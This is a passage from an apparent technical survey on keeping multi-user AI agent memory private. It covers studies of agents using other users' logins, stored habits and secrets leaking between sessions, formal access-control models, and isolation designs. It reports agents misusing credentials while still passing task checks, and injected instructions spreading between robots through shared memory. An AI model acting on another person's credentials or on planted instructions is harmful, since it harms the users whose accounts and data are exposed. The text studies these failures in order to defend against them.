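- It can keep one store but record an owner for each entry, and search only the entries that belong to Ben.
- It can search everything, then have ordinary code discard Ana's entries before they enter Ben's context.

The fixes fail in different ways. A separate store doesn't help if the harness opens the wrong one. An owner filter has to work on every search, and MemClaw's fleet filter didn't. A check on the results would catch such errors, but if Ana's entries took all five places, Ben would get nothing. All three fixes also need the right owner on each entry.

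### One user's login in another user's task

Suppose the clinic's assistant can also order repeat prescriptions from a pharmacy's website and stores the patients' logins. If it retrieves and uses Ana's login while serving Ben, Ben's order goes through Ana's account, which is another example of the confused deputy problem, but without an attacker.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how often such a mistake does harm. They separate three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's login enters the context, behaviour (B) that the agent acts with it, and state (S) that the other user's account changes. The probability of harm is then

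P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B)

This assumes that an agent can act only with a login in its context, and that nothing else can change the other account. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps that the researchers used.

In one experiment, a single store held all 763 logins of AppWorld's 99 users, and the search retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, at least one note contained another user's login. Across 54 versions of the store and search, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only giving each user a separate store reduced it to zero.

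But agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash never used one in 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and used one in 3 of 60 runs when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used none in 30 runs with the second kind of note.

In a deliberately dangerous test of what makes an agent act, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's working login and varied only how the memory described it. In the "record" versions, a heading presented the list as the user's own logins and invited the agent to use them directly. In the "note" versions, each line was a sentence about an earlier session. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other user's login.

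| Wording | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with a warning | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Note without an owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Note that names the owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

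For DeepSeek with an ownerless record, P(E) was 1, P(B | E) was 31/35 and P(S | B) was 10/31, so the other account changed in 10 of 35 runs (29%). This count excludes many other misuses that only read someone's e-mail, which can also be harmful.

The last two rows differ only in the owner's name. Across both of the study's task sets, adding the name cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. The effect persisted when usernames were phone numbers, so the models weren't simply matching a name to a similar username. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own logins was less effective. With the ownerless record, it still left 13 misuses for DeepSeek and 25 for Sonnet. However, when the memory was correct, each model completed three to five fewer tasks successfully with the named notes.

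However, a name in the text does not control access. When the memory wrongly listed the requester as the owner of every login, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19, even with the notes. The login system has to supply the name, because a model's guess can be wrong.

The test's high rates aren't estimates for real services, because agents misused a login mainly when the user's own was missing and the memory held one alternative. When the memory also held the user's own login, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and 0 for Sonnet. The user's own login is often missing in a pooled store, where all five notes belonged to other people for 79.5% of the required apps. But agents misused logins less often when there were several wrong candidates than when there was only one.

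A company that checks only whether tasks succeed could miss an agent using another person's login. In 29 runs, agents did this and still passed AppWorld's official checks. In one of those runs, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine checks.

### Habits that spread between users

One user's sessions can also contaminate another's. Yang and colleagues studied this problem in agents that apply one user's harmless habit to another user's request. In their "last year" example, one user's stored explanation changed the next user's patient count from 0, the correct answer, to 2.

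To show that the stored explanation caused the error, the researchers ran each later request with and without it. Let S be the shared state before the first user's session and S⁺ the state after it. For a later user u with request x, they compared

y⁻ = f(u, x, R(S)) with y⁺ = f(u, x, R(S⁺))

where R retrieves material from the state and f is the agent. The request and the rest of the state are the same, so a difference between the answers points to what the first session left behind.

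They wrote 34 such habits by hand. Some changed the meaning of a term such as "last year", some changed how the agent processed data, for example by rounding costs, and some changed how it approached a task. In a simulated Slack workspace, one user agreed that the agent should skip messages with links when counting activity, since these were "usually automated". Another user later asked for a ranking by total messages and got one that left out valid messages.

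The stored habits changed 57% of later runs in the Slack workspace. With EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to query hospital databases, they changed 60% of later runs on one set of patient records and 71% on another. On the second set, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than error messages or blanks, so a user would have had no obvious reason to distrust them.

The researchers then had a model clean each interaction before the agent stored it. The model was to keep the facts and useful steps and remove personal conventions, or store nothing if it couldn't separate them. The rate fell from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33% for EHRAgent.

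The difference comes from what each system stores. The Slack agent stores only conversation, so once the cleaner removes the sentence about links, there is nothing left to copy. EHRAgent also stores the code that answered each question and reuses it as an example. The cleaner can delete "last year means the past 12 months" from the text, but if it leaves a 12-month date condition in the code, the agent can reuse that condition for the next query. A rounding command is easy to locate, but a convention that affects how the whole program joins and counts records may have no single line to delete.

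These rates describe a narrow set of cases. The researchers chose habits that would cause an error if reused, and paired them with related requests that the agent had answered correctly when those habits were absent. All runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be better at noticing that a convention belonged to someone else. The code problem doesn't depend on the model's age in the same way, because a stronger model can still copy a working query whose date condition looks reasonable.

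### Secrets that form across sessions

Separate stores would protect Ana from Ben, but not from what her own agent pieces together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested this with MemJoin, a set of 288 invented histories. In each, several sessions together reveal a secret that no single session contains. One history concerns a tenant called Mara:

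1. One session explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for rent arrears at a neighbourhood centre.
2. In another, the user's next payment date depends on a sequence that follows a renewal.
3. A third links that sequence to Wickerway Circuit, under Mara's name.
4. A fourth gives the date, 23 October 2029.

The user later asks the agent for a message telling the letting desk that a payment date has changed. The message doesn't have to mention arrears. If it says that Mara is on the arrears schedule at that centre and gives the date, the agent has disclosed a fact that nobody told it outright.

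A filter that checks each session before storage could easily miss this. Three validator models confirmed that no single session was enough to recover the secret, and validation also required at least two of them to recover it from the full history.

The researchers tested six memory systems, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B to write the answers. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The systems disclosed 5.9% to 13.9% of the secrets. The model disclosed 22.9% when it received the whole history instead, and none when it received no history.

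A low disclosure rate doesn't necessarily mean better protection. LangMem had the lowest rate, but it gave the model the service, place and date together in only 60.2% of runs. A-Mem had the highest rate and supplied all three in every run. With A-Mem, the model also disclosed 15 secrets that it had kept when it read the full history, so a memory system can make some connections easier for the model to state.

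To test the role of links between records, the researchers replaced the names and codes that connected them but left the service, place and date visible. In the cases where all three stayed visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for MemGPT. The next table compares this change with four others on all usable cases, giving the percentage of secrets disclosed and then the percentage of tasks completed.

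| Change | A-Mem | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 / 20.1 | 11.1 / 18.1 |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2 / 20.2 | 5.9 / 20.9 |
| Personal values masked or made vaguer | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 7.0 |
| Linking names and codes replaced | 5.6 / 19.2 | 1.4 / 20.6 |
| Only one record retrieved | 0.0 / 13.2 | 0.0 / 16.0 |
| Filter on the answer | 0.0 / 27.8 | 0.3 / 28.1 |

The filter had information about what each task permitted, which a real harness may lack. Completion rose mainly because some tasks required answers to leave out unrelated personal details, and did not rise similarly on tasks that tested content. Replacing the links also made answers to content tasks less helpful, which the table doesn't show. The models that wrote the answers had at most 31 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models.

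### Memory that draws out more

A long-lived memory can also change what the user says. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users over 80 sessions each. Every user had 24 attributes, such as occupation, income and health insurance, taken from a real but anonymised census record. After each session, the agent added a summary to its record of the user, which it could read during later sessions in only one of the two settings.

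Leakage was the weighted share of attributes that a model could correctly infer from the whole record. By the later sessions, leakage was higher with memory than without it for all four models tested, and the gap generally grew. Answers were also better with memory, most of all in how they followed on from what the user had said before.

At the clinic, the process might look like this:

1. Ana says she can't come on Friday because her shift has changed.
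2. The agent records this. A month later it offers her a time "after your shift at the warehouse", which is partly a guess.
3. Ana replies, "Yes, but I'm only there until March."
4. The record now contains her workplace and the fact that her job is temporary.

The data fit this account. In the first session, when the memory was empty, users stated or confirmed an attribute in about 14% of their messages both with and without memory. The rates also differed little in users' opening messages of later sessions. The gap appeared only after the agent had replied, when users disclosed an attribute in 18.5% of later messages with memory and 12.1% without. Kaneko and colleagues then removed the agent's mentions of some attributes for ten sessions. Users' later disclosure of those attributes fell about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict, so each disclosure had made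 further ones more likely.

Users couldn't easily protect themselves against the agent's guesses about them. If Ana corrects a wrong guess about her job, she reveals the right answer, but if she says nothing, the agent may store the guess as a fact. Declining to answer also revealed information, because users without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than users who had it. After a refusal, the model's guesses shifted towards "not insured", even for users who had insurance.

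The most effective measure was to tell the agent not to state, presuppose or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them. In the two models tested with this instruction, leakage fell to about the level without memory, and the answers kept most of the improvement that came from memory. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored summaries reduced answer quality more.

A language model simulated the users, so their willingness to confirm things may differ from that of real people. In a trial with eight people, the agent inferred more new attributes about each person when it used memory. This supports the direction of the result but gives little evidence of its size.

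### What each study counts as a failure

It is tempting to rank the studies by their percentages, but they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | When it records a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PiSAs* | Inappropriate items | Agents share the item in at least one of three runs | 9.2% to 57.9% |
| So and colleagues, exposure | Apps that a task requires | Another user's login enters the context | 84.7% in the main set-up |
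| So and colleagues, behaviour | Runs | The agent acts with that login | 0% to 5% with retrieved notes; 80% to 94% with ownerless records in the stress test |
| Yang and colleagues | Later users' runs | A stored habit changes the outcome | 57% to 71% |
| MemJoin | Invented histories | At least two of three answers state the whole secret | 5.9% to 13.9% with Qwen3.5-9B |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Personal attributes | A model infers the attribute from the record | Higher with memory by the later sessions |

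If Ana's pharmacy login enters Ben's context and the agent ignores it, the result is a failure when we count exposure but a success when we count behaviour. The two rates from So and colleagues differ this much even though they come from the same kind of pooled store. In Kaneko and colleagues' study, the record may never reach anyone else, so their "leakage" measures what would be at stake if it did.

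*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that records several of these events separately. The researchers hide private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, where an agent may come across them while doing another task. They check whether the agent opens the file, then whether the fact reaches the text passed to the memory writer, the user's own memory, or another user's memory.

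Counting only disclosures would also give a high score to an agent that refuses every request. One of the three tests in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore gives each resource a list of authorised users and scores the agent on both providing the resource to them and withholding it from everyone else. The other two tests cover conflicting orders from people of different rank and finding a meeting time. According to So and colleagues, the study shows that agents fail to separate the interests and privacy of different users.

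Researchers who score a system on both service and silence also have to decide what is private. *Who Remembers What?* bases this on individuals' survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. For example, Ben might not mind if the whole clinic knew about his vaccination, while Ana might want only the records agent to know about hers.

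## Formal rules for who may read which state

Suppose the clinic allows only Ana, Dr Weiss and the records agent to see Ana's prescription. It needs some assurance that no chain of reads, summaries and writes will pass it to any other person or agent. Nobody can test every chain, but if the harness follows a simple enough rule, a short proof can cover them all. The method dates from the 1970s, when the main concern was military secrets.

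### Ordered labels

Bell and LaPadula began developing a mathematical model of computer security in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Rushby restates the finished version in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (1986). The model has two central rules. Users may read an item only if their clearance is at least as high as its classification, and an untrusted program may not write to anything classified below the level it is working at.

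Without the ban on "writing down", a program permitted to read a secret file could save a copy in an unclassified one. Rushby quotes Bell and LaPadula, who describe the model as concerned with "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". An LLM agent is an untrusted program even if nobody has attacked it, because nobody can guarantee what it will write.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave rules for the information itself, including results that a program computes from several sources. A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊕ B is the label for a combination of the two. If a program computes b from a₁ to aₙ, their labels must satisfy

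a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b

The arrow is transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A system that checks each step therefore also checks every chain of steps.

In one of Denning's examples, a label is a set of properties such as "medical" and "financial". Information may flow from A to B (A → B) when A ⊆ B, and combining two labels means taking their union. At the clinic, opening hours could have the empty label ∅, Ana's prescription the label {Ana}, and her remarks in session `s17` the label {Ana, s17}. Since ∅ ⊆ {Ana, s17}, a request in her session may read the opening hours. The reverse doesn't hold, so the harness must refuse to write her session data to application state. This rule would have stopped the records agent's tip about patients "like Ana" if the harness had labelled the tip according to what the agent had read.

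Applied strictly, the order also blocks useful writes. If Ana says that she prefers Fridays, saving this to user scope moves it from {Ana, s17} to {Ana}, which counts as writing down. Bell and LaPadula exempted trusted subjects from the ban on writing down. In an agent system, the equivalent might be a small piece of ordinary code that asks Ana before saving anything.

Denning also counts flows in which no data is copied. Suppose a program books forty minutes if Ana's file lists an antidepressant and otherwise leaves the default of twenty. The calendar then reveals something about her file in both cases, even when the program changes nothing. The calendar entry therefore needs the file's label. With a language model, the cautious assumption is that everything in the context has affected every word of the output.

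### When one person belongs to several groups

Nested scopes work as long as each user has one place in the hierarchy. Suppose Dr Weiss's personal assistant writes to patients on the doctor's behalf, and two patients, Ana and Ben, attend a sleep course with a group chat. The clinic could put both their user scopes inside a course scope. But if Ana also joins a patients' council without Ben, her user scope has to sit inside two groups that don't contain each other. Tagging each item with a user doesn't solve the problem. The course date from the group chat and the prescription Ana mentioned in private would both carry her tag, so the tag doesn't show which of them Ben may see.

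Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, replaces the hierarchy with lists of participants. Each item F keeps its audience, Aud(F), which is everyone who was present when the harness recorded it. For each turn C of a conversation, V(C) is the set of current viewers. The harness may put the item into the context only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The rule requires every current viewer to have been in the recorded audience. The assistant's owner, here Dr Weiss, belongs to every audience and counts as a viewer of every turn. Liu treats people and agents alike, so a recorded audience could also leave out the booking agent. MemClaw's scope condition checks whether one requesting agent may see an item, while Liu's checks everyone present.

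The rule reverses Denning's subset order, because a longer list of permitted readers means fewer restrictions. The table applies the rule to four items and five conversations.

| Item and recorded audience | Weiss alone | Weiss and Ana | Weiss and Ben | All three | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours (everyone) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New course date, from the group chat (Weiss, Ana, Ben) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
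| Ana's prescription, from a private chat (Weiss, Ana) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dr Weiss's plan to change jobs (Weiss) | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Ben can get the course date by asking in his private chat, but he couldn't if each conversation had its own store. He can't get Ana's prescription in either chat.

### Four consequences

Let Adm(C) be the set of items that the harness admits in turn C. Liu derives four properties from the rule.

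**One-way confinement.** If an item is in Adm(C), then V(C) ⊆ Aud(F) by definition, so everyone viewing the turn is in the item's audience. Data can move from the group chat to Ana's private chat, but it cannot move back once her private remarks have been added.

**A smaller audience can allow more recall.** Suppose V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂) and the harness admits an item in C₂. Then V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂) ⊆ Aud(F), so the harness also admits the item in C₁. If Ben leaves the conversation, the assistant can still use everything it could before and may gain more, including the prescription.

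**The harness allows only public data when it doesn't know who the viewers are.** If it can't determine who is present, it sets V(C) to U, the set of all possible participants. The condition U ⊆ Aud(F) then holds only if the item's audience is everyone.

**Containment of planted items.** Suppose Ben privately sends the assistant a "note for the whole course" asking patients to send their medication lists to his address. The harness records the note's audience as Dr Weiss and Ben, regardless of its wording. By one-way confinement, the note can never enter a context while Ana is a viewer. It can still mislead the assistant when Dr Weiss is using the assistant alone, so containment protects confidentiality but doesn't make memory trustworthy.

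Contamination between users is limited for the same reason. If Ana explains in private that "morning" means before nine, that explanation can't affect an answer to Ben. It can still affect a later answer to Ana when she means something else by the word.

### Zero leaks by construction

Liu tested an implementation on 79 invented scenarios, including private facts, group chats, uncertain viewers and planted items. Liu counted the forbidden facts in the assembled context before a model answered, and found none. The context kept the permitted facts in all 79 scenarios. The harness also fell back to public data in all 16 cases that called for it.

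The check that produced these zeros is best read as a test of whether the code follows the rule. The harness compares two sets and leaves out any item that fails the comparison, so the model never receives it. A single leak would have meant a programming error, and a run without any model gave the same result. The comparison system, which applied no audience rule, included forbidden facts in all 79 scenarios because Liu defined it to do so. The results don't measure how discreet a model is, and they can't be used to estimate a leak rate in real use.

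In September, Liu (2026) reported a much larger test in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, running 10,000 generated histories with several participants on two separately built stores. None of the 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, while a search that ignored audiences put at least one into 82% of its contexts. The test suite also caught 71 deliberately faulty versions of the code.

The proof doesn't guarantee recall, so the recall results are more informative. When the search returned five items, both stores found 97.2% of the evidence that viewers were entitled to, compared with 67.4% for the search without audiences and 74.0% for separate conversation stores. In the search without audiences, facts about other people displaced permitted facts from the results. The histories came from templates and the test used one keyword-based ranking method, so the size of the advantage may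 differ with other histories or ranking methods.

### Leakage as a forbidden pair

Liu's rule controls what enters a context. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* instead defines a leak by where an action sends data. Let x be the content that the agent sends, L(x) the set of sources it came from, and D the set of destinations. R is the set of permitted pairs. Cross-context leakage occurs when

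∃ s ∈ L(x), ∃ d ∈ D such that (s, d) ∉ R

A single forbidden pair makes a reply a leak. If a reply to Ben draws on the clinic's opening hours and Ana's file, it is a leak because (Ana's file, Ben) isn't in R, even though he may read the opening hours. By this definition, Ana's file could be in Ben's context without a leak until the agent sent him some of it, but under Liu's rule, admitting the file to that context would already be a violation.

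The definition is harder to enforce because L is an ideal function that nobody knows how to build exactly. It would have to identify which parts of the context a model used to write a sentence, even after paraphrasing. Liu's rule avoids this problem by deciding before the model runs. The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user and doesn't specify how permissions should pass from an orchestrator to a sub-agent.

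Even so, the definition explains a weakness in many security tests. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps a lawyer on Monday with a brief involving a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday, a lawyer from a different case team asks an unrelated question, and the agent mentions the witness. The agent was allowed to learn the name on Monday, and Friday's session looks like ordinary helpfulness on its own, so a test that examines each session separately would miss the leak.

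Suppose a tester clears the agent's memory after Monday. On Friday, nothing the agent sends can come from Monday's file, so the forbidden pair can't occur and even a careless agent passes. To detect the leak, a test has to keep the memory, change the user and record where each item came from.

### What the harness has to get right

Liu's guarantee depends on correct identities, correct labels and a check on every route from memory to a context.

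Identity is the most vulnerable of these. If the clinic's web server accepts `ana` from Ben's browser, the harness will apply the rule correctly but treat Ben as Ana. The list of viewers can also be wrong, because it comes from the messaging service, which lists only the participants in the conversation. When Ben's sister sat beside him, the service would have listed only Ben, and the rule would have let through his remark about losing his job.

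A label records only who heard something, so if Ben tells the group about Ana's diagnosis, the label includes everyone there in the audience, even though the diagnosis is Ana's. The rule also ignores purpose, so it would allow access to Ana's prescription when she only wants to move an appointment. To keep labels reliable, Liu uses ordinary code that assigns them from the conversation's membership and doesn't store an item if that membership is unclear. NeuSymMS wouldn't meet the requirement that code assign the labels, because it has a model choose the scope.

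The third assumption failed in MemClaw when code that fetched items by identifier checked only the tenant. A harness can have the same gap in a log search, a cache or a tool that queries the database directly. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu audited three kinds of store and found that every route either applied the check or withheld the data.

Computer-checked proofs can remove mistakes in the reasoning, but they still start from assumptions. The theorems in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cover the interpreter that calls the model, which leaves less room for a mismatch between proof and program. The theorems about memory integrity in *PerMIT* (2026) assume that source labels are correct, stored blocks never change and screens show users the real content. They don't establish that a language model used as a verifier is accurate.

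### Summaries, inferences and side signals

A summary has no original audience, because nobody was present when an agent combined the sources. The shared "playbook" in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* is a typical example. In Liu's first paper, only the owner can read graph summaries that may combine information from different audiences.

The second paper extends the proof to summaries whose sources are all on record. If the sources can't be kept separate, the summary's audience is the intersection of their audiences. For example, if Dr Weiss and Ana may read one note, and Dr Weiss and Ben may read another, only Dr Weiss may read a summary that combines them. Using the union would show each patient the other's data. If the record of sources is incomplete, the harness must suppress the summary because it can't calculate a safe audience.

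A deeper problem is that Denning's rules let people infer secrets from facts they are allowed to read. If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so anyone who may receive two facts separately may also receive them together. If Ben may read that patient 2087 is Ana and that patient 2087 sees Dr Weiss, he may read both, even though together they suggest her diagnosis. A stricter label for the combination would help only if Ben also lost access to one of the facts.

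Someone would also have to recognise the dangerous combination in time. Yang and colleagues point out that when an agent stores a harmless date or code, the records that make it sensitive may not exist yet. In the MemJoin tests, all the clues came from the user's own sessions, so an audience check would have admitted them when the user was the only viewer. That check wouldn't have stopped the agent from putting the secret into a message for someone else.

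Signals outside the text are another exception. Denning excludes covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the system is, and Liu excludes side channels in general. These signals include the response times that revealed shared prompt caches, and can include an agent's choices. *AgentTell* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which a browser agent sees a secret on one page and later makes a choice that a different operator can see. That operator never sees the agent's context, but the choice may depend on the secret. A choice that matches the secret in one session could also reflect a fixed preference, so the test includes runs in which the agent hasn't seen any secret.

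If the assistant answers "not allowed" when Ben asks for Ana's file but "not found" when he asks for a stranger's, he learns from the refusal that Ana has a file. Liu's direct lookup returns "not found" in both cases. Forbidden items can also affect the word statistics that a search engine uses to rank permitted ones. Removing that influence would require separate statistics for each audience, which Liu's systems don't have.

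### The cost of overblocking

The rule withholds some data that everyone present already knows. If Ana and Ben each tell the assistant privately that the course has moved, the assistant has two items with different audiences and can't use either in the group chat. Liu accepts this loss because merging the audiences would require the system to judge whether two remarks mean the same thing.

New members cause a similar problem. If another patient, Carla, joins the course, V(C) grows and none of the group's earlier non-public items can enter the shared context. Liu's second paper allows an explicit grant of one item to one exact audience. Dr Weiss could use one to share the course date with the enlarged group without sharing the rest of the history. Separate grants don't combine, so an item recorded with Ana and later granted to Dr Weiss and Ben could appear in Dr Weiss's private chat with either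 patient, but not in a chat with both.

Access rules are harder to apply when identities are uncertain. Liu tested seven kinds of fault, including missing, forged and conflicting evidence of who was present, and compared four ways of responding while the fault remained uncorrected.

| Response to uncertain identity | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the evidence anyway | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
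| Use public data only | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Quarantine the item until someone resolves the identity | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Reserve the item for the owner until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

These results come from a small number of planned probes, so they don't predict how much a real clinic would lose. All three cautious responses prevented exposure, but even the least restrictive one withheld about a quarter of what people were entitled to see. A clinic that often can't tell who is present would therefore gain more from better login records than from a different fallback.

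## Trials of isolation and access checks outside the model

If Ana's prescription never enters Ben's context, nothing he writes can extract it. Liu's audience rule keeps data out this way by comparing lists of people. Companies more often use separate machines, separate stores or a permission check on each read. The table starts with the design that separates customers most.

| Design | Leak it stops | Leak it leaves | Main cost |
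|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment for each tenant | From one clinic to another | Between patients of one clinic | Every model and database runs once per clinic |
| A virtual machine for each session | Through variables and files that sessions would otherwise share | Through databases outside the machine, and between agents inside it | Slower first replies |
| A store for each user | Through a search of everybody's entries | Between agents serving the same user | Users can't reuse each other's results |
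| A shared store with a check on each read | Any read that the policy forbids | Through routes without a check, or wrong labels | A short delay, and rules to maintain |

### A deployment for each tenant

The company that runs the clinics' assistant could give each clinic its own models, databases and tools. A faulty search at one clinic then could not return another clinic's data. But Ana and Ben attend the same clinic, so keeping their data separate would require another safeguard.

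*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) compares the cost of separate and shared deployments. With N tenants and M models, separate deployments require N × M copies, while shared ones require M. For 20 clinics and 3 models, that is 60 deployments against 3. Sharing wouldn't cut the hardware bill twentyfold, because the three deployments would have to carry all 20 clinics' traffic. But each of the 60 separate deployments would need capacity for its own busiest hour and would stand idle for much of the night. A company that pays for its models by the token avoids this hardware cost, but with separate deployments it would still have 20 databases and 20 sets of tools to maintain.

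Clinics can share a model because it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may reveal anything in its context, so the harness has to keep forbidden data out of the context before each call. This safeguard doesn't cover what the model learned in training. If the company trained a shared model on patients' files, no check on later reads could remove Ana's file from it.

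### A virtual machine for each session

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs customers' agents on a service called AgentCore Runtime. In its standard form, the service gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and files. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the machine stops by default after 15 minutes without activity or 8 hours in total, and AWS then clears its memory. If a user writes again under the same session ID after that, the service starts a new machine, which delays the reply.

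This design would prevent a fault like the one in Agno, where simultaneous runs overwrote each other's session state, because Ana's and Ben's runs would share no variables. It wouldn't have prevented the mix-up in the TypeScript kit for MCP if all the machines called one shared server, since the error occurred in that server. Long-term memory also lies outside the machine, as AWS offers a separate service for data that should outlast a session. Anything an agent saves there needs its own protection.

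AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code running inside the machine can read the agent's credentials, and that file permissions have no effect. If the billing agent saved Ana's card code to a file, a booking agent in the same machine could open it. AWS also lets customers run agents on ordinary rented servers. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* says that agents on the same server must all trust each other, even if they run in separate containers.

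Agents in one session can have separate contexts. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this with simulated kitchen robots. Normally, a single model call took in every robot's observations and returned an action for each. When one robot's observations contained a harmful instruction, a second robot acted on it in three of five runs with the shared call and in none of five when each robot had its own call.

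Chance could easily produce that difference in so few runs (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17). But a version with three robots and separate calls also had no contamination in five runs, and the mechanism is clear, because separate calls kept the instruction out of the other robots' observations. The robots still shared a planner and a memory. When the researchers reworded the instruction to fit the second robot's task, it spread through the shared memory, and that robot acted on it in one of five runs.

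### A store for each user

A separate store is one of the three fixes from *MemLeak*, and it was the only arrangement in So and colleagues' experiment that kept other people's logins out of every context. However, it prevents an agent from reusing for Ben what it has already looked up for Ana.

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the extra calls to knowledge bases that result from keeping memories separate. Five users put questions to six agents, each with sole access to one knowledge base on a subject such as business or health. When half the questions were the same for all users, a shared memory reduced these calls by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 0.90 with the shared memory and was slightly lower with separate ones.

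A clinic would save much less, because few answers about Ana's file are useful to Ben. The questions they both ask, such as when the clinic opens, concern data that belongs in application scope anyway.

### Relevant and permitted

A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a query, whoever owns them. Arceo and Narsing therefore require a document to pass two tests. For a query q from user u, the search may return only

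{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the access policy. Documents that the policy forbids are excluded, no matter how relevant they are.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested this rule in OGX, an open-source framework formerly called Llama Stack. They built the system they tested. Their trial used one shared collection with 100 documents from each of three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments). They ran the loop of model and tool calls either in the customer's own program (the client) or on the server, and ran retrieval with or without the access check. In each of the four combinations, they sent 300 probes in which a user from one tenant searched for another tenant's material.

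The check reduced the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. The researchers also sent 90 probes containing prompt injections, such as false claims of authority.

| Loop runs on | Access check | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time | Queries per second with 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s | 5.4 |
| Client | Yes | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s | 4.2 |
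| Server | No | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s | 2.2 |
| Server | Yes | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s | 2.6 |

Near-total leakage without a check is to be expected, because the probes asked for material that the shared collection contained, and a single forbidden passage in the results counted as a leak whether or not the model repeated it. The zeros, like Liu's, mainly show that the code applies its rule. The injections failed because the check doesn't read the prompt.

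The check worked equally well on the client and the server, but a customer can alter a program on their own computer to skip the check. Running the loop on the server prevents this. That advantage is inferred from the design; the trial did not test it, because the client always behaved as intended.

### Delay and lost results

Arceo and Narsing report that the check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store about 5, and the policy decision itself less than one. The delay is too small to notice beside a model call of several seconds. In the table, the runs with the check were even slightly faster, because the outside model's response times varied so much. Moving the loop to the server added far more time, about three seconds per request.

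Users can also miss passages they wanted if the system checks access only after the search. For databases that can't filter during a search, OGX fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. Recall, the share of the wanted passages that the user received, fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 passages to 0.100 with 1,000 passages and 0.002 with 50,000.

In a store with 50,000 notes about all patients, the 25 closest matches to Ben's question could all concern other people, and he would get nothing once they were filtered out. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, which avoids this problem. In a separate comparison on artificial data, their check put the right passage first as reliably as a separate index for each tenant did.

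The guarantee holds only if the login system connects each user to the right tenant, each document has a correct owner that nobody can change, and the database applies its filters faithfully. The trial didn't test the first condition, because it used a simple stand-in for a login system to match tokens to tenants. MemClaw's fleet filter shows that the last condition can fail. The probes also tested only access across tenants. OGX's policies can separate individual users too, but a clinic that configured only the tenant rule would leave Ana's file open to Ben.

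### Checks based on agents, sources and labels

Rezazadeh and colleagues use a finer rule than ownership by a tenant. At each moment t, one graph records which agents each user may use, and another records which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. When agent a serves user u, it may read a memory item m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that helped create item m, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) is the set of agents user u may use now, and R(a, t) is the set of resources agent a may use now. If the records agent writes a note from the medical files, a receptionist who may use only the booking agent can't get the note through shared memory. If Dr Weiss loses access to the records agent on Friday, the doctor also loses access to the notes that agent wrote on Monday.

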